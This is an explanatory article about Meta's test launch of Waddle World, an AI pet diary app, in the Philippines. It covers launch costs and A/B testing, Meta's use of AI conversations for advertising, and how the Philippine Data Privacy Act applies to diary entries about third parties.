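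Cost matters more for an AI diary than it did for earlier phone games, because each page requires a language model and perhaps an image model. If a page cost half a US cent (an invented figure), a million people making one page a day would cost Meta $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. That is little to Meta, but the cost rises with every extra conversation and drawing, and a limited launch lets Meta measure demand for them.

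Developers can also give different users different versions of an app. For example, Meta might send the weekly email to a random half of its new users and compare how many in each half still use the app after 30 days. If the true figures were 10 per cent with the email and 8 per cent without it, Meta would expect about 50 and 40 people to remain from two groups of 500. But even if the email had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in four. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, Meta would need about 3,200 people in each group.

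A test country therefore has to be small enough to limit the damage and large enough to supply thousands of new users for each comparison. Even then, the results come from people who chose to try a new app. They are probably more interested in cute animals or new technology than people who would join after a worldwide release.

### Why companies test in the Philippines

Meta has not said why it chose the Philippines, but mobile game developers have used the country for limited launches for years, often alongside Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

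The Philippines has more than 110 million people, many of whom use English, one of the country's two official languages. A developer can test an English product there without translating it. Filipinos are among the world's heaviest users of social media, mostly on phones, and Facebook is especially popular, so Meta can reach possible testers through its own apps. Advertising to them generally costs less than advertising to Americans, which matters when a company must recruit thousands of people for each comparison.

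Other companies have also run tests in the Philippines. GadgetMatch's *TikTok is testing an AI bot in the Philippines* describes Tako, a chatbot TikTok tested there to help people search for videos and to answer general questions. GadgetMatch treated this as a rare case of the country getting something first. That seems at odds with the long history of game tests there, but most limited launches are so quiet that local users may not realise they are in one.

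Language would be a particularly good reason in Waddle World's case, because the pet has to understand what people say to turn their day into a story, whereas people can enjoy a fashion app mostly through pictures. However, English cannot be Meta's only concern, because Pocket also depends on written descriptions and Meta tested it in Portuguese-speaking Brazil. Meta may just be spreading out its tests. Pocket, Waddle World and Style Sketch started in a total of five countries, with no overlap, which would keep the tests from competing for the same users.

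Meta may also have kept the app out of the United States because an app that is unavailable there attracts less attention from American regulators, lawyers and reporters while its makers are still finding faults. No source shows that this influenced Meta, and the American technology press soon covered the app anyway. The choice does make Filipino users the first to discover how the pet reacts when someone tells it something serious.

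Heavy use of social media in the Philippines could make the results look better than they would elsewhere, because people who already spend hours a day on their phones may find it easy to add a pet. Mixed language could have the opposite effect, because software has more trouble transcribing people who switch between English and Filipino mid-sentence than people who speak only English. Users might give up on a pet that keeps getting their stories wrong. If few people there keep using Waddle World, Meta will need to work out whether they disliked the idea or were put off by transcription errors.

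## What Meta may do with what users tell the pet

People who tell a pet about their day will sometimes mention an illness, a debt or a quarrel, and usually other people too. Loupia raises the question of what happens to these stories. Meta's general privacy policy probably covers much of this, and Philippine law limits what the company may do, but it isn't entirely clear how either applies to a pet that writes a diary.

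### The privacy forms in the app stores

Apple and Google both require developers to fill in a public form about the data an app collects. Apple's privacy label lists types of data, such as audio or health information, and what the developer uses them for. Google's "Data safety" section covers how an app collects, shares and handles data. The detailed reports on Waddle World don't give the contents of either form, or mention any privacy terms specific to the app.

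The purposes Meta gives for using what people tell the pet would be the most informative part. If Meta listed only "app functionality", it would be saying that it needs users' entries just to run the diary. "Advertising" or "personalisation" would mean a wider use.

Even a complete form would leave some questions open. Developers fill in the forms themselves, and neither store shows data that an app sends off the phone only to answer a request and does not keep. The phone could therefore send every recording to Meta without audio appearing on the label, as long as Meta deleted each recording right after transcribing it. The forms also list types of data rather than subjects, so "user content" could mean a story about lunch or one about a relative's illness.

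### Advertising based on AI conversations

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see (Meta, 2025). The change took effect on 16 December 2025 and covers voice and text. For example, Meta says that someone who chats with its AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Meta's policy already allowed it to collect these conversations, as Gizmodo points out, but using them to target advertising was new.

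As an exception, Meta does not show people advertisements based on conversations about their health, religion, politics, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. This protection applies only to advertising. The American version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to run, personalise and improve its products using specially protected information that people choose to provide, but not to use that information for advertisements.

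The announcement covered "most regions", and Meta hoped to extend the change everywhere. Press reports at the time named the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the exceptions, but not the Philippines.

Meta defends the change as an extension of how it already uses likes and posts, and writes that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. It also points to its advertising preferences and feed controls, but the announcement offers no setting that keeps AI conversations out of advertising altogether. The comparison with likes is weaker for a diary than for a chat about hiking, because people may tell a diary things they would never post or "like" on Facebook.

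Besides using conversations for advertising, Meta may use them to develop and improve its AI, for its own products and for other companies. Its staff can review information manually in some cases, and Meta can hand it over in response to search warrants and court orders. Meta promises never to sell people's information but shares some with service providers and other partners. Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that researchers have raised concerns about privacy, people's lack of control, and companies using people's vulnerabilities to manipulate them.

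Meta revised its privacy policy on 23 July 2026, adding details about AI agents and about how it personalises people's experience of its AI. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of such documents, gives the same date. Under the revised *Privacy Policy* (2026), Meta still uses conversations with AI features to personalise advertisements.

### Whether the policy covers Waddle World

ConductAtlas shows that the policy applies to "Meta Products", so it covers Waddle World only if the app is one. A 2021 list of the company's products suggests that it could be. Facebook, as the company was then called, included the apps of its NPE Team, which released small experimental apps, and any other app offered under its data policy. A few products with their own privacy policies, such as Messenger Kids, were exceptions.

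That last category is circular, since the policy covers any app that Meta offers under the policy. If Meta still defines its products this way, whether the general policy covers Waddle World depends on which privacy policy the app's store listings link to. A link to the general policy would be strong evidence that it applies, while a separate policy could set stricter or looser rules.

The advertising change applies to "AI at Meta", which, according to Naidu, is Meta's collective name for the generative AI features across its products. A pet that uses a language model to turn speech into diary pages would fit that description. Meta could still decide not to use the pet's conversations for advertising, or not to show advertisements in the app.

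What Meta can do with a diary entry also depends on how the user signs in. Meta combines information across the accounts a user has added to the same Accounts Center, its system for managing several accounts together. According to Meta's announcement, for example, conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp don't affect what people see on its other apps unless they have added their WhatsApp account. If Waddle World requires a Facebook or Instagram login, Meta could easily connect a diary entry with the ads its author sees. If users can sign up with just an email address, that connection might be harder to make.

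The general policy therefore probably covers Waddle World, but Meta hasn't confirmed this in the published documents. Meta could clarify this with one sentence in the app.

Meta has explained more about what it does with the data of people who use Muse, its personal AI agent, than with that of Waddle World users. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta can by default use what people ask its models through Muse, but users can turn this off. Each user's workspace is meant to be private, though it runs on Meta's computers. Meta was also working on a confidential version whose contents it could not see, and hoped to release it before the end of 2026.

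None of this shows how Waddle World works, because the pet does much less than an agent that acts on people's behalf, and Meta may have built it quite differently. But Muse shows that Meta can let users turn off this kind of use, which would be valuable in a diary.

### One entry, from recording to email

Suppose a user in Manila tells the pet: "My sister Liza started dialysis today. I stayed with her all morning, and now I have to find money for the taxis."

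The table shows what could happen to this invented entry in the app if the app works in the usual way and Meta's general policy applies. Meta has not confirmed either assumption, and it may keep less than the table shows.

| Step | What Meta might keep | Who could see or hear it | What deletion would have to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The user's voice, and perhaps Liza's if she is in the room | Staff or contractors checking the quality of transcription | The sound file and any backups |
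| Transcript | The two sentences, possibly with errors | Staff reviewing a fault or a safety concern | The text, and copies in technical logs |
| Stored memory | "The user's sister Liza is on dialysis" | The user, if the app displays its memories, and Meta's staff in some cases | The memory, and any summary based on it |
| Diary page | The pet's version of the day, with a drawing | The user, anyone who borrows the phone, and Meta's staff in some cases | The page, the drawing and the written instructions for the drawing |
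| Weekly email | A sentence about Liza's treatment | Anyone with access to the inbox, and possibly the email provider | Meta's copy, but the user must delete the one in the inbox |

Meta may never keep the recording, because the app could transcribe speech on the phone and send only the text. That would protect Liza's voice if she were talking in the background, but the text would still mention her name and treatment.

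Stored memory may be the most sensitive part, even though it is the shortest. To learn about Liza from the recording, someone would have to find it among many others and listen to it, but software can easily search the memory. The memory also affects later conversations. If Liza has a transplant next year and the user never mentions it, the pet could keep asking about dialysis.

The email carries a separate privacy risk because other people may see it outside the app. Many people read email on a work computer or a shared tablet, and a subject line about Liza's week at the clinic could appear on a locked screen. Meta could avoid this by sending only a link to the diary, but the email would be less charming.

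The entry's first sentence is about dialysis, a health subject, so under Meta's exception it should not lead to advertisements for kidney clinics. The second is about money worries, which are not on Meta's list of excluded subjects. An advertising system could treat it as interest in loans, much as it treats a chat about trails as interest in hiking. Excluding health may therefore not exclude the money worries that follow from illness. No report shows Meta using diary entries this way, and it may have other safeguards.

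### What it would take to delete the entry

Suppose the user regrets the entry the next day and deletes the diary page. In a badly designed app, this would delete only the page, because the pet's memory of the entry is stored separately. The weekly email on Sunday might then say that the pet hopes Liza is feeling better.

A better app would track which copies came from which entry, so that deleting the page would also delete the recording, the transcript, the memory and the drawing, or at least offer to. This is harder when a memory draws on several entries. For example, if the user has mentioned Liza on ten days, the app may have combined those mentions into one short description of her. If the user then deleted one entry, the app would have to rewrite the description from the other nine, and it could only do so if it had kept them.

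Two other uses are harder to reverse. If Meta has trained a model on the entry, deleting the text doesn't undo its effect on the model. That effect would probably be tiny, since the entry is one among billions, but the only certain way to remove it would be to retrain the model without the entry. And if the entry has added "loans" to the user's advertising interests, Meta would have to remove that interest separately.

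Meta's policy says users can view, download and delete their information, but it sets no single fixed period for keeping it. Meta decides case by case, based on whether it needs the information to run a product, comply with the law or serve other purposes such as preventing harm, and it may keep some information for longer. Users therefore can't tell from the policy how soon Meta would erase a deleted diary page from its computers.

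### What Philippine law requires

The Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012 gives people rights over information about them and limits what companies may do with it. The law can apply to foreign companies that handle information about people in the Philippines and have a link with the country, such as doing business there. The National Privacy Commission enforces the law.

The Act has stricter rules for what it calls sensitive personal information. Its list of sensitive subjects only partly matches the subjects Meta keeps out of advertising.

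| Subject of an entry | Excluded from Meta's advertising | Sensitive under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes |
| Religion, politics, ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Trade union membership | Yes | Not listed |
| Age, marital status, education | Not listed | Yes |
| An alleged crime | Not listed | Yes |
| Money worries | Not listed | Not listed |

Ordinary diary entries will often contain sensitive information by this standard. Liza's dialysis could count, and so could a remark that a brother has separated from his wife or that a cousin failed a school year.

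Companies may use ordinary personal information on several grounds, including a contract with the person or the company's own legitimate interests. Neither is enough for sensitive information, which the Act prohibits companies from using unless an exception applies, such as medical treatment, a legal claim, or consent given beforehand for a specific purpose.

Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and must leave a written, electronic or recorded trace. If the illness were the user's own, a clear question at sign-up might be enough to let Meta keep health details for the diary. The same consent would less clearly cover training AI models, which is a different purpose.

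### The sister who never agreed

The illness in the example is Liza's, and she may never have heard of Waddle World. Under the Act, her sibling can consent for her only with specific authority to do so.

The Act covers information that identifies someone when combined with other information, and Meta has plenty of other information. Facebook users can list their relatives on their profiles, so a first name and the word "sister" could be enough to identify one person. Meta might respond that it doesn't know who Liza is, but that argument would be stronger if Meta kept the diary separate from its other products.

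A user who tells the diary about a sister's illness has probably done nothing wrong. The Act does not treat people as responsible for data they handle for personal, family or household affairs, and this seems a clear case. But the exemption is for individuals, so it may not protect a company that stores the diary.

Meta's better defence is that a strict reading would cause trouble for almost any online service that stores what people write. Email, cloud storage and note-taking apps are full of remarks about other people's health, and nobody expects those people to approve each one. This defence is persuasive when a company only stores the user's words for the user. It is less persuasive when the company's software extracts a fact about Liza and saves it, and weaker still if the company uses that fact to improve its AI, because it is then acting for its own purposes. It is unclear where the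 Commission or a court would draw the line.

Where Meta's policy addresses information about other people, it mostly permits Meta to collect it. The wording quoted by Gizmodo covers information "you or others share with or send to AI at Meta". According to Naidu, the company also records what others tell its AI about a user. If Liza has a Facebook account, she could therefore learn from the policy that Meta may receive information about her in this way, but not that her sibling had mentioned her dialysis to a pet.

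### Access, erasure and the Commission's powers

Under the Act, people can ask a company what information it holds about them, where it came from and who has received it. They can also have mistakes corrected. A full answer to a Waddle World user should include stored memories as well as diary pages, because a memory can be wrong without the user ever seeing it.

The Act gives people the right to have information erased if they can show that it is false, incomplete, outdated, unlawfully obtained, used for unauthorised purposes or no longer needed. The Act's implementing rules add further grounds, including the withdrawal of consent when the company has no other legal basis for keeping the information. Someone who simply changes their mind about a diary page would probably rely on withdrawing consent.

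Liza has the same rights but would find them hard to use. She would have to learn that the entry exists, and Meta would then have to search her sibling's diary for it. Telling her what it found would reveal what her sibling had written in private. A sensible compromise might be to delete the stored memory and stop any other use of the information but leave the page for the user, though the Act doesn't set this out.

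The Commission confirmed in its December 2024 guidance on AI that the Act applies to AI systems that process personal data, including during training and testing. Companies should explain a system's purpose and risks, assess its effect on privacy, limit the data they use and give people a practical way to exercise their rights. For Waddle World, this would at least mean telling users clearly whether their entries train Meta's models, rather than leaving them to work it out from a policy that covers all of Meta's products.

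In 2018 the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to notify hundreds of thousands of Filipino users whose information attackers had accessed through a security flaw. That case concerned a breach rather than AI, but it shows that the Commission was willing to give a large foreign platform orders about Filipino users' data.

The Commission's fines are unlikely to worry Meta much, because rules from 2022 cap them at five million pesos (less than $100,000) for a single violation. The Act's criminal penalties are more serious. Using sensitive information without consent or another legal basis carries three to six years in prison, but prosecutors would have to bring the case in court. An order to stop using the data would probably matter more, because Meta is testing the app in only one country and could not continue without users' entries.
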